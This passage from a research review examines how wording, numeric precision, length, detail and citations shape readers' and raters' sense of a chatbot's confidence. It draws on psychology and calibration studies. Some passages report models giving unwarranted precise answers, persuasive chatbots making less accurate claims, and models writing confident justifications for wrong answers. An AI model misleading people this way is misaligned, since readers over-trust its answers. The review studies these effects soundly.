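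Every answer in that test had a hedge, so the test cannot show how well the scorer distinguishes between statements without hedges. People had also rated the hedges rather than these particular answers. On the 800 more varied texts from Ghafouri and colleagues, the best combination reached 0.680. Both figures may be slightly too high, because Liu and colleagues used the same comparisons to choose the combination.

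The scorer in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* uses three small language models, each scoring a sentence three times. Its rank correlation with human ratings was even higher, at 0.85. The ratings come from a benchmark by Tao and colleagues. Only 64 of its 1,622 sentences are in the high-confidence group, so it mainly tests whether a scorer can tell stronger hedges from weaker ones. The scorer's prompt also included example phrases with human ratings from the same research, so this comparison may not be fully independent.

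The way Tao and colleagues selected the ratings probably made agreement easier. They asked language models to write sentences at five levels of confidence, then discarded human ratings that were far from the average for the intended level. They kept about 12,800 of the 50,000 ratings. The filter removed careless answers, but it may also have removed real disagreement about how confident a sentence sounds.

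Tao and colleagues also trained a small scoring model. On the 100-point scale, its typical error was about 7 points when trained on human ratings, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 with a simple prompt. Another version, trained on labels that gave every high-confidence sentence the maximum score, had a typical error of about 9 points. In the example printed in the paper, most of the high-confidence sentences are plain statements, so this version learned to score plain statements as completely certain.

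Human ratings can miss the same signals as word lists if the instructions are narrow enough. Tao and colleagues told people to "focus only on word choice and tone", and Ghafouri and colleagues defined an assertive statement as one that uses "clear, decisive language". People who follow such instructions may disregard an exact date or extensive detail, even if it would impress them in ordinary reading. A scorer could match their ratings perfectly and still miss those signals. Pei and Jurgens asked more openly how certain a finding seemed, which left raters freer to consider content.

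Even when focusing on wording, people do not always give plain statements the maximum score. Five people rated the benchmark item "The first meeting between Luce and Graham happened in South Carolina" between 70 and 85, with an average of about 78. A sentence that began "I'm positive that" averaged 90. These two sentences state different facts, so they cannot settle how plain statements compare with boosters, but 78 is well below the score that a prompt for unhedged sentences would require.

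The gap can distort research on whether models express their confidence accurately. Liu and colleagues use a measure that starts at 1 and subtracts the average difference between how decisive each claim sounds and how confident the model is internally. Suppose a model is 78% confident and makes one plain statement. Scoring the statement as completely decisive gives 0.78, which makes the model appear overconfident, while scoring it at the human average of 78 gives a perfect 1.

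## Do precise numbers and narrow claims signal confidence?

"The bridge opened in 1847" and "The bridge opened in the 1840s" contain no certainty phrases, so removing such phrases changes neither. But the first is more precise, and experiments since the 1990s, mostly with numbers, suggest that people take precision as a sign that the speaker knows the answer. That inference has some basis with human speakers. A chatbot can produce an exact figure as easily as a vague one, so the same inference may mislead someone rating its answers.

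### Why an exact figure suggests knowledge

The inference relies on two of Grice's maxims. Under the maxim of quality, speakers should say only what they have evidence for, and under the maxim of quantity, they should give as much information as the listener needs but no more. A speaker who knows the decade but not the year can follow both by saying "the 1840s", since "1847" would go beyond the evidence. A speaker who knows the year and thinks the listener wants it has no reason to withhold it. So a listener who hears "1847" from a cooperative speaker can infer that the speaker knows the year.

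The inference fails if the speaker would have named a year in either case.

Listeners also assume that speakers have a reason for giving fine detail. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, asked 45 people to compare two reports of a marathon winner's time, 2 hours 48 minutes and 2 hours 48 minutes 2.92 seconds. Neither report mentioned the runner-up, yet 82% of participants thought the second was more likely to convey that the race was close, which would be a reason to include hundredths of a second.

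### Precise speakers seem more confident

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) asked people directly how confident a precise speaker seemed. In their first experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, participants saw answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions. Some answers were whole numbers, such as 21 miles, and others had two decimal places, such as 20.85 miles. Participants judged the people who gave more digits to be more confident. The effect also extended to whole numbers, since InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* gives "2,611 miles" and "2,600 miles" as another contrast from the study.

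In the second experiment, 163 paid participants guessed the prices of products, as in the television game "The Price Is Right". Members of an audience suggested prices, some round ($60) and some not ($63), and participants chose which of them would advise in later rounds. They preferred the precise advisers. This is weaker evidence about perceived confidence, because a participant might choose the person who said $63 for another reason, such as suspecting that they had seen the price tag. But the task is closer to what a rater does when choosing between two answers.

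The units of a number can have a similar effect. In a 2012 paper, Zhang and Schwarz found that a duration seems more precise and reliable to people, and influences their judgments more, when it is given as "120 minutes" instead of "2 hours". The effect disappeared when the speaker seemed untrustworthy, self-interested or incompetent in the subject. The Gricean account predicts this, because a listener who doubts the speaker's honesty or expertise can no longer assume that the speaker chose units to match the precision of the evidence.

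The ratings Pei and Jurgens gathered suggest that one exact number may not change the impression of a whole answer very much. But a rater comparing two otherwise similar answers could notice the difference.

### Does it matter that the speaker is a computer?

Zhang and Schwarz also tested whether precision matters when a number comes from a machine. They told 112 people the retail price of a DVD drive, either $30 or $29.75, and asked what the retailer had paid for it. For half of them, the price came from a major retailer. The other half chose three online shops and watched a program apparently fetch the prices and average them.

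When the retailer gave the price, participants guessed that the cost was $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the precise one, which suggests that they took the precise price to be more informative. When the program gave the price, the gap was $7.60 for the round price and $8.10 for the precise one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and Schwarz conclude that precision influences people only when somebody appears to have chosen it to communicate something.

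There are two reasons to doubt that people see chatbots as programs of this kind. If they did, raters should ignore the difference between "1847" and "the 1840s". First, the program in the experiment reported an average, and averages often come out at odd amounts, so the extra cents would have meant little even if a person had calculated it. A chatbot writes sentences in which the level of precision looks like a choice. Second, people treat a chatbot's other word choices as meaningful. Participants in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues distrusted the AI agent's hedged openings, which they probably would not have done if they thought its wording conveyed nothing.

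The result is also fairly fragile. The 112 participants were divided among four conditions, about 28 in each, and the difference between the retailer and the program only just passed the usual threshold for significance (p < .04). The experiment measured how far a number shifted people's estimates, not how confident the speaker seemed. A direct test would show people the same chatbot answer with an exact year and with only a decade, and ask how confident the chatbot seemed.

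Precision also has to be relevant to the question. In another study, Zhang and Schwarz told participants that the basketball player ranked fifth for shooting had a success rate of either 50% or 50.2%. Participants' estimates for the player ranked eighth averaged 41.0% after the round number and 47.3% after the precise one. For the player ranked 108th, the extra decimal made no reliable difference, presumably because knowing the fifth player's rate to a fifth of a percentage point doesn't help in estimating the rate of someone ranked so much lower.

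### Can a number be too precise?

Readers might see excessive precision as a sign of carelessness or bluff. If so, the influence of advice should rise with precision up to a point and then fall. In *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, Schultze and Loschelder (2020) tested this prediction against the simpler one that more precise advice always has more influence. Among their 195 participants, influence tended to rise with precision, although not at every step, and they did not find the predicted fall.

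*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a "congruence principle", proposed by Budescu and Wallsten, that the precision of an estimate should match the uncertainty of the thing estimated. By this principle, a speaker who gives an exact prediction for something nobody could calculate should lose credibility. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* similarly treats precision as a cue to expertise unless the precision seems unwarranted.

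A reader will probably accept "1847" as the year the bridge opened, because towns record such dates. The figure of "12,413 passengers" is more doubtful, and might impress one reader but make another wonder who counted them. Only a reader who knows something about the records of the period can tell which reaction is right, so raters without that knowledge are the most likely to be misled by false precision.

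In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that people generally followed advice more when it came with a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the right answer with a stated probability. This seems to conflict with the preference for precise advisers, but readers can see from an interval such as "between 11,000 and 14,000" how far off the figure might be, and they may take that as a sign of careful work. With a round number such as "12,000", they have to guess how approximate it is.

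Round numbers are also ambiguous in the impression they give of the speaker. *Context, precision, and social perception (2022)* compares how people judge speakers who say "forty-nine minutes", "about fifty minutes" and "fifty minutes". The precise and openly approximate versions led to different impressions of the speaker's status and friendliness, while impressions of the bare "fifty" were more flexible. A mask that deletes "about" turns "about fifty minutes" into the ambiguous "fifty minutes".

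### The risk in a narrow claim

The same exactness that makes a claim sound sure makes it easier to get wrong. Suppose that the available evidence justifies a belief about the bridge's opening date that follows a normal distribution, centred on 1847 with a standard deviation of 10 years. If a claim covers a window of w years centred on 1847, its chance of being right is

P(right) = 2Φ(w / 20) − 1

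where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The 20 is twice the standard deviation, because half of the window lies on each side of the centre.

| Claim | Window | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1847" | 1 year | 4% |
| "It opened within five years of 1847" | 10 years | 38% |
| "It opened within ten years of 1847" | 20 years | 68% |
| "It opened within 25 years of 1847" | 50 years | 99% |

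("The 1840s" is slightly worse than the ten-year window in the table, at 37%, because 1847 is not in the middle of the decade.)

All four claims describe the same belief, and all can be stated without a booster or a hedge. Yet "1847", the one likely to sound surest, has a 96% chance of being wrong. For it to have a 90% chance of being right, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.3 years, or less than four months. A reader who infers from "1847" that the writer knows the year is in effect assuming that the writer's evidence is this good.

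A speaker who cared only about being right would always choose the widest window, but nobody wants to hear that the bridge opened some time between 1700 and 1950. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe the choice of grain as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In three studies they asked participants to rank estimates in order of preference, and the rankings fitted a model that adds the two considerations together. In general form, with lower scores better, such a model is

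Penalty = |t − m| / g + k × h(g)

Here t is the true value, m is the middle of the estimate and g is the estimate's width. The first term is the error divided by g, so a narrow estimate that misses by ten years is penalised more than a wide one that misses by the same amount. In the second term, h is a function that rises with width, and k is the weight the listener places on informativeness.

*Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), a follow-up paper, describes one of the comparisons. Participants saw two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the true number was 159. Only the second estimate contains 159, but 90% of participants thought the first was better.

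The model can account for this. "140–150" has a midpoint of 145, which misses by 14, or 1.4 grains. "50–300" has a midpoint of 175, which misses by 16, but that is only 0.06 of a grain. If h is, for illustration, the natural logarithm of the width, the penalties are about 1.4 + 2.3k and 0.06 + 5.5k. The narrow estimate then wins for any listener whose k is above about 0.4. (The midpoint of the narrow estimate was also slightly nearer the truth, so some participants may have preferred it for that reason.)

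Those participants knew the right answer. A rater who doesn't know it and can't look it up can't calculate the first term, and can judge only the width. If the bridge actually opened in 1843, then with k = 1 and the same logarithm, "1847" has a penalty of 4, all of it for error, and "the 1840s" has a penalty of about 2.5, so an informed rater should prefer the decade. A rater without the true date can calculate only the width penalties, which are 0 for the year and 2.3 for the decade, so the year looks better.

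Yaniv and Foster point out a similar imbalance in ordinary conversation. Speakers get credit for being informative as soon as they speak, but they get credit for accuracy only when somebody finds out the answer, which may never happen in a rating task.

### Do people's numbers reflect what they know?

The precision of an answer can signal confidence only if people choose how precise to be based on their evidence. In *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011) tested the link between precision and confidence with a memory task. Forty people read 40 facts, each containing a four-digit number that did not end in zero. After a short break, they answered questions about 20 of the facts and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The researchers counted the zeros at the end of each answer, treating fewer zeros as more precise.

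Participants rounded about half of their answers, although none of the numbers they had read was round. They tended to give more precise answers when they were more confident (average within-person rank correlation of 0.42). More precise answers also tended to be more accurate, but this correlation was weaker (0.22). Confidence ratings were only slightly more strongly correlated with accuracy (0.27).

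When Welsh and colleagues controlled for stated confidence and left out people whose precision never varied, the correlation between precision and accuracy was still 0.18. A listener can therefore learn a little about accuracy from how a person rounds, even after asking how sure the person is.

Seven participants never rounded. Their answers missed by an average of 23.3%, compared with 12.6% for everyone else, and their own confidence ratings were slightly lower, yet a listener would probably have taken them for the best informed. When they didn't know the last digits, they seem to have typed something anyway. Seven people are too few to support firm conclusions, but a similar group appeared in the pilot studies.

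Taking a rounded number too literally causes the opposite mistake. Welsh and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier study in which 123 petroleum professionals gave ranges they were 80% sure contained the right answer. Only 42% of the ranges did. Most of the endpoints were round numbers. When the researchers treated them as approximate, widening each end by half of the smallest unit given, the figure rose to 51%, so some of the apparent overconfidence came from reading round numbers as exact.

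An experiment by Yaniv and Foster gives stronger evidence that people match precision to knowledge. They gave 44 students 42 general-knowledge questions, each with up to six answer scales. For a historical date, the scales ranged from the entire period, through centuries and decades, to the exact year. Students picked one scale per question and marked one interval on it, as if answering a friend. For each scale, the table compares how often the students' answers were right with how often they would have been right if the students had used that scale for every question.

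| Scale chosen | Right when chosen | Right if used for every question |
|---|---|---|
| Second coarsest | 51% | 67% |
| Third | 37% | 43% |
| Fourth | 46% | 24% |
| Fifth | 55% | 13% |
| Finest | 56% | 5% |

(Answers on the coarsest scale were always right, because it covered the whole range.)

The most precise answers were right 56% of the time because students mostly saved them for questions they could answer. If they had given an exact figure every time, 5% would have been right. Precision is therefore a reasonable signal of confidence from a person, even though making any single answer more precise also makes it more likely to be wrong. Wider answers also tended to have larger errors, with an average correlation of 0.82 within each student's answers.

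The precision of an answer was a poor guide to whether it was right, since even the coarser intervals missed about half the time. People who answered the same questions with ranges they were supposed to be 95% sure of did no better, and only 43% of their ranges contained the truth. Yaniv and Foster (1990) suggest in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, an earlier paper on the grain scales, that people choose a grain, or level of precision, about as wide as the error they expect. On this view, someone who says "the 1840s" means "I may be out by a decade or so", and a listener who takes this as a promise that the date lies between 1840 and 1849 has misunderstood.

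The bridge belief fits this pattern. With a standard deviation of 10 years, the median error is about 6.7 years. In the grain-scale study, people's median error was typically about 0.7 times the width of the range they chose, so an error of 6.7 years implies a range just under 10 years wide. A typical student with this belief would therefore say "the 1840s" and be right a little over a third of the time.

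Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that respondents often gave more precise answers than their own confidence supported, particularly on questions they knew little about. On those questions, any answer vague enough to feel safe was too vague to be worth giving, and many respondents chose to be informative. When they were allowed to say "don't know", some did so instead.

The same preference appears in claims without numbers. Yaniv and Foster describe experiments by Bar-Hillel and Neter (1993) in which people read a description of a person and guessed the person's field. They often chose a narrow category such as physics over the natural sciences as a whole, although anyone in physics is also in the natural sciences. In one experiment, they did so even when the wider category had a higher expected payment.

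In an essay, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author argue that people who guess too narrowly may be trying to say something informative. A narrow guess therefore need not mean that the speaker is overconfident, and a listener who treats it as a sign of knowledge may be mistaken.

### Getting models to be vaguer when unsure

A language model builds its answer piece by piece from probabilities, so writing "1847" takes no more research than writing "the 1840s". It could still learn to be only as precise as its knowledge allows, as the students did. But results on SimpleQA, which asks for specific dates, numbers, people and places, suggest that models have often given precise answers without good reason. GPT-4o answered only 38.2% of the questions correctly. The questions were chosen to be hard for GPT-4, so this result exaggerates how often GPT-4o's specific answers are wrong in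 ordinary use.

In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme propose a method that makes an answer less specific until the model can support it. Asked for the largest city in the United States, a model that leans towards Los Angeles might add a hedge ("Possibly Los Angeles") or decline to answer. Under their method, it says "a coastal city", which is also true of New York, the correct answer.

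The method has four main steps:

1. The model answers the same question 100 times, and a second model groups answers that mean the same thing. An unsure model may name Los Angeles, Chicago and New York in different attempts, each time as specifically as the last.
2. Starting from the most common answer, the method adds other answers to form larger and larger sets. It adds similar answers first, so a set that starts with "2020" takes in "2019" before "2016".
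3. For each set, a model writes a claim that covers the answers inside it and, as far as possible, excludes the rest.
4. The researchers use questions with known answers to decide how large a share of the 100 attempts a claim must cover to keep the error rate below a chosen limit.

The last step gives a statistical guarantee, but only about the average error rate on similar questions. If the model gives the same wrong answer in all 100 attempts, the method has no basis for making that answer vaguer.

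Jiang and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on SimpleQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Accuracy rose as the answers became less specific and stayed close to the guaranteed level. On SimpleQA, once Llama's answers were vague enough, they were right more often than GPT-4o's specific ones. The method gave some answer to every question, and it also beat a method that declined to answer when unsure, by a wide margin on SimpleQA.

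The comparison with GPT-4o is less impressive than it sounds. The test counted a vague answer as right if it was relevant and consistent with the known answer, and vaguer claims pass that test more easily. When the model was asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, "Kiev" was wrong, and so was a vaguer answer that mentioned only the centre or east of Ukraine. The answer that passed described the birthplace as an important Ukrainian centre of culture and history, which is too vague to identify the town. A separate measure of how much information the answers contained fell steadily as accuracy rose, as expected from the trade-off.

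Simply asking a model to be vaguer worked less well. When Jiang and colleagues told Llama to rewrite an answer until it was confident enough, it tended to produce claims with very little content. After training on about 3,800 examples from the full method, the model adjusted claims from biographies to the requested confidence level more reliably than the untrained version, and a larger share of the claims were supported by Wikipedia.

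If a model expresses doubt by giving a less specific answer, that doubt would remain after certainty phrases were removed. Deleting "possibly" from "Possibly Los Angeles" leaves the rater with a false claim stated flatly, but "a coastal city" contains no such phrase to delete. However, the rater may not recognise the vaguer answer as an expression of doubt. Jiang and colleagues measured accuracy and information but did not test how people react to the vaguer answers. A rater who sees "the 1840s" beside another model's "1847" might reasonably conclude that the second model is more knowledgeable, even if the only difference is that the first limited its answer to what its evidence supported.

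## Do extra detail and length signal confidence?

An answer can seem well informed just because it is long or detailed. Experiments with chatbots and with courtroom testimony suggest that people often trust fuller accounts more than bare ones. A person who can say a lot about a subject has usually learned about it, but inferring knowledge from the length or detail of a chatbot's answer is no more reliable than inferring it from plain statements or exact figures.

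### Words, claims and vividness

Longer answers tend to have more words, more claims and more vivid details, but a writer can change any one of these while holding the others nearly still. Take "The bridge opened in 1847" as the starting point:

- More words: "As for when the bridge opened, the answer is that it opened in 1847." This has 14 words instead of 5 but makes the same claim.
- More claims: "The bridge opened in 1847, cost more than planned and closed in winter." This is slightly shorter than the padded version and makes three claims.
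- More vividness: Suppose the answer adds that a farmer drove some animals across on the first day. Changing "some animals" to "nine geese" adds no words, but the reader can now picture the scene.

Padding shows effort at most. Extra claims could suggest knowledge because they imply that the writer has plenty of material to draw on. A vivid detail suggests that the writer or their source was there, and a pointless one may do this especially well because nobody has an obvious motive to invent it.

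Experiments rarely separate detail from length. The easy way to lengthen an explanation is to ask a model for a longer one, which usually adds new claims, and shortening an explanation removes claims too. Readers may also trust an answer more because its explanation gives good reasons. A finding that people trust longer explanations could therefore be due to the extra words, the extra claims or the quality of the argument.

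### Longer explanations of the same answer

Steyvers and colleagues ran the most direct test of length. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions. Each of the 301 participants, all in the United States, saw 40 questions with a model's explanations of its answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They did not see the model's own probabilities.

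The researchers define two gaps between people and models. The calibration gap is the difference between how closely people's estimates match the model's accuracy and how closely the model's own probabilities match it. To measure the mismatch, they sort the estimates into bands, such as 80–100%, and calculate

Calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |average confidence in band b − share of right answers in band b|

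where n_b is the number of estimates in the band and N is the total. Zero is perfect. The discrimination gap compares people's discrimination with the model's, on the measure that Tao and colleagues also used: the chance that a right answer scores above a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default.

| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, people |
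|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities were a much better guide. The calibration gap was large for the exam questions, where people mostly overestimated the models, and small for the trivia. The choice of questions probably made people look worse calibrated than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers included many hard questions to cover the whole range of model confidence. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a broader sample of 5,000 trivia questions right but only 63% of those in the experiment, so a participant who expected its usual performance would have trusted it too much.

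The second experiment, with another 179 people, varied the length of the model's explanations and the certainty stated in them ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"). Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third type, about nine words long, gave only the answer and the statement of certainty.

Both wording and length changed people's estimates. The paper reports the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference versus no difference. Each step from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure" raised estimates, with a Bayes factor above 100 for every model. Short explanations raised estimates above those for bare answers, with a factor above 100, and long explanations raised them further, with a factor of 25. The effects are therefore very unlikely to be flukes, but Bayes factors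 don't measure how many points each effect added.

The extra length made people more confident in both right and wrong answers, but it did not help them tell the two apart. Discrimination averaged 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one.

Wording could help people judge accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a chatbot that sounds sure only when its internal confidence is high, by keeping only the responses whose wording already matched that confidence. People's discrimination between right and wrong GPT-3.5 answers was then 0.694, compared with 0.589 for the default explanations. The 0.694 figure uses the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that worked best on the same data; the average across all the cut-offs tried was 0.649. A mask that deletes certainty phrases would therefore remove a signal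 that can be made informative and leave length, which didn't help people judge accuracy.

The design does not isolate the number of words, because going from nine words to 24 adds a reason, and going from 24 to 115 adds more claims. The "not sure" prompts also asked the model to explain why it was not sure, so some of the extra text consisted of doubts. Every explanation in the second experiment included an explicit statement of certainty. Length may matter more without one, but the experiment did not test this.

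### Later studies with chatbots

Steyvers and colleagues used models from 2022 to 2024, and newer models write differently. Later research supports the general finding but does not repeat the test exactly.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions with a chatbot's help, and the researchers varied whether the chatbot gave an explanation and whether it gave sources. When the chatbot was right and gave no sources, adding an explanation raised participants' agreement with it from 67.2% to 78.2% and their average confidence in their final answers from 4.55 to 5.26. When the chatbot was wrong, the explanation lowered participants' accuracy to 17.2%.

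In the exit questionnaire, 28 participants wrote that they had not followed the chatbot's answer when it came without an explanation. One complained that "one sentence answers felt incomplete". Short answers can evidently make people suspicious, at least when they have just seen the same chatbot write more.

*Trust Me on This* (2026) gave participants a task closer to a rater's. They saw two answers to the same query, one objectively better, and chose the one they found more trustworthy. Many chose the worse answer when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable. Clarity and usefulness are good reasons to like an answer, so detail explains only part of this preference.

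Neither study changes length alone. A cleaner test would show people a current chatbot's claims both with and without padding, then add claims while keeping the word count fixed.

### Trivial details in court

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied how detail affects credibility. Bell and Loftus (1988), in *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, gave participants two court cases with conflicting eyewitness accounts. In a civil case about a car that had hit a pedestrian, more detailed testimony made a side more credible and influenced how participants divided the blame. In a robbery and murder case, more detail from the prosecution's witness affected judgments of guilt. Some participants explained that a witness who remembered minor details probably remembered the culprit better.

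The next year, the same researchers published two experiments on details that hardly mattered to the case. In the first, described in *Detailed information mitigates confidence inflation* (Iida, Itsukushima and Mah, 2020), a witness said that somebody had picked up either "a few store items" or "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". The researchers varied the detail separately for the prosecution and the defence, and whether the shopper was the suspect or a boy unconnected to the crime. More detail made the witness more credible and, when it came from the prosecution, made the suspect seem more likely to be guilty. The detailed version is only seven words longer, so length is an unlikely explanation.

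Bell recounts the best-known result, from the second experiment, in *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* This time the researchers varied only the detail given by the defence's witness, who said that the defendant was not the culprit. In one version, the prosecution's witness admitted that she could not remember the items. In that version, 47% of participants found the defendant guilty when the defence testimony was vague, compared with 6% when it mentioned the Milk Duds and Diet Pepsi.

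When nobody asked the prosecution's witness about the items, the same detail had no statistically significant effect. Participants seem to have used the detail to compare the two witnesses' memories, which they could do only after one witness had admitted a gap in memory.

The distinction matters when raters compare answers. If one answer gives the bridge's passenger count and the other leaves it out, the second resembles the witness who was not asked. If the second answer says "No ticket records survive", it resembles the witness who could not remember. Raters who see an invented figure in one answer might therefore mark the other down more for admitting that the count is unknown than for leaving it out. This is an inference from a mock trial, but an experiment with chatbot answers could easily test it.

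Attempts to repeat the courtroom results have had mixed success. In *Effects of Detail in Eyewitness Testimony on Decisions by Mock Jurors*, Heath, Grannemann and colleagues (1997) had 283 students read about a convenience-store robbery. Giving details improved a witness's ratings if the opposing witness gave none, whether the items mentioned were typical of such a shop or unusual. But Bell reports that he and a co-author found no significant effect of minor details on perceived honesty in four studies published in 1994, although the original explanation concerned memory rather than honesty.

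Iida and colleagues had 136 students rate a witness who had been 50% confident at the police line-up but claimed to be 100% confident in court. Depending on the version, the witness gave no reason for the change, said he had since remembered the suspect stealing "some items", or named the items as two packs of Clorets and one of Mintia (Japanese mints). Ratings of accuracy, consistency, reliability and the suspect's guilt were slightly higher when he named the items than when he said "some items", but none of these differences was clear. The sample had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

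Whether the witness gave a reason mattered more than how detailed it was. Students rated the suspect as clearly more likely to be guilty when the witness gave even the vague reason than when he gave none. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar pattern, with stronger evidence for a difference between no explanation and a short one than between a short explanation and a long one. Much of the benefit of a longer answer may therefore come from the first reason it gives.

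In a second experiment with 132 students, the remembered items belonged to a shopper unconnected with the robbery. The results were evidence against any difference in perceived accuracy between the vague and detailed versions. Overall, the evidence suggests that trivial details can impress people, mainly when a rival account lacks them, but the gap between 6% and 47% is probably close to the largest this effect gets.

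### Claims per conversation

The largest test of whether the number of claims matters comes from research on political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk to one of 19 language models, most of which were meant to change their minds on a political issue. The researchers randomly assigned each persuading model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or using facts and evidence.

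Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, the instruction to use facts and evidence moved opinions the most, by 10.60 points, while a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.34.

The researchers also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. They used GPT-4o for most of the counting, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Strategies that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. The average correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but the plausible range ran from 0.05 to 0.99 because there were only eight strategies.

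A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found a closer relationship between the number of claims and persuasion. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when constrained. Across AI and human persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship also held among human persuaders alone, so it does not depend on people thinking computers are especially knowledgeable.

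These studies measured changes of opinion, not how sure the persuader seemed. A participant might change her mind because one of the 37 claims was a good argument she had never heard, without forming any view of the chatbot's confidence. The studies also counted claims per conversation, which doesn't distinguish dense writing from long writing. They do show that masking certainty phrases would leave a powerful influence on readers in place, whether or not that influence works through perceived confidence.

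Hackenburg and colleagues report that the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Participants were presumably persuaded anyway because they did not check many of the claims.

### Citations that few people open

Citations give an answer visible support without lengthening its text. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues invited 303 people to ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers cut every answer to three sentences at most and attached no links, one link or five. The links were either search results for the answer or links chosen at random from those for other people's questions.

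Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. With random citations, trust was 0.27 points lower than with relevant ones, leaving an advantage of about 0.13 over no citations. The paper presents this as evidence that even random citations increase trust, but each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, so the 0.13 difference could well be chance. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

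Participants looked at the links for just under 10% of the answers that had any (193 of 1,976), even though they only had to move the mouse over a number to see the web address. Most of the added trust must therefore have come from the presence of the links. Answers with five links were not rated significantly higher than answers with one (8.17 against 8.10), much as a first reason seems to have more effect than later ones.

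### Is a longer answer more likely to be right?

Other things being equal, an answer with more claims is less likely to be entirely right, which is a reason to trust longer answers less when judging everything in them. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that n claims are all right is 0.95^n, or 77% for 5 claims and 36% for 20. The extra claims don't make the main claim less likely to be true, though, so a rater who judges only the main claim has no reason to mark a long answer down.

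Length could still be evidence about the main claim if models wrote more when they knew more. Steyvers and colleagues set the length by instruction, so their experiment cannot show whether length is informative when models are not told how much to write. A model with plenty of reliable information has more to report, but an unsure one can also write at length by listing alternatives, restating the question or arguing around what it doesn't know. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 explain at length why it was not sure of a physics answer, it spent several sentences on whether two carts that had stuck together might be moving in different directions. To find out whether long answers more often come from knowledge or doubt, researchers would have to compare the lengths of right and wrong answers that models wrote without instructions about length or certainty.

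An explanation may also be a justification written after the fact. In the experiment, the model received its own answer in the prompt and had to explain it, so wrong answers came with arguments too. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in ordinary answers, because a model that has already written an answer tends to continue with text that fits it. If so, a thorough defence of an answer is weak evidence that the answer is right.

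Evidence from eyewitnesses doesn't support the rule either. Bell reports that Wells and Leippe (1981) found that people who correctly identified a culprit were less accurate about peripheral details, perhaps because they had been looking at the face rather than the surroundings. A language model doesn't divide its attention that way, so the finding may not carry over. But it shows that even with people, the jurors can be wrong to infer a good memory for faces from a good memory for trivial details.

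If length is unrelated to accuracy, it misleads a rater most when she compares two answers of different lengths. Suppose her estimates average 66% for right answers and 60% for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 15 points in each group. Assuming normal distributions, she will rank a right answer above a wrong one 61% of the time, roughly as well as the participants who read default explanations. If extra length adds 10 points to the wrong answer, a figure invented for illustration, she will prefer the right one only 43% of the time. If both answers were equally long, the added points would cancel out.

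### Details that a rater can check

Detail can also be evidence, because a rater can check it. "The bridge opened in 1847" gives her one thing to look up. An answer that also names the engineer, the builder and the newspaper that reported the opening gives her several more. If a model that invents an answer gets half of such details wrong, a rater who checks three of them will find at least one error seven times out of eight.

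Longer explanations also have more room for mistakes that readers can notice without doing any research. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which sources and inconsistencies made people rely less on wrong answers, although an inconsistency doesn't prove that an answer is wrong. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, one of GPT-3.5's short explanations begins by doubting the correct answer, A, and ends by declaring that the answer is D.

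In some tasks, explanations improve judgment. *LLM4Trust* (2026) gave 20 volunteers 12 questions that asked them to evaluate trust, with and without a model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by about 29% and their confidence by about 25%. The study is small, but it shows that a rise in confidence isn't a problem when accuracy rises with it. The explanations probably helped because readers could follow the reasoning. A fluent paragraph about a country's capital wouldn't help a reader who doesn't already know the capital.

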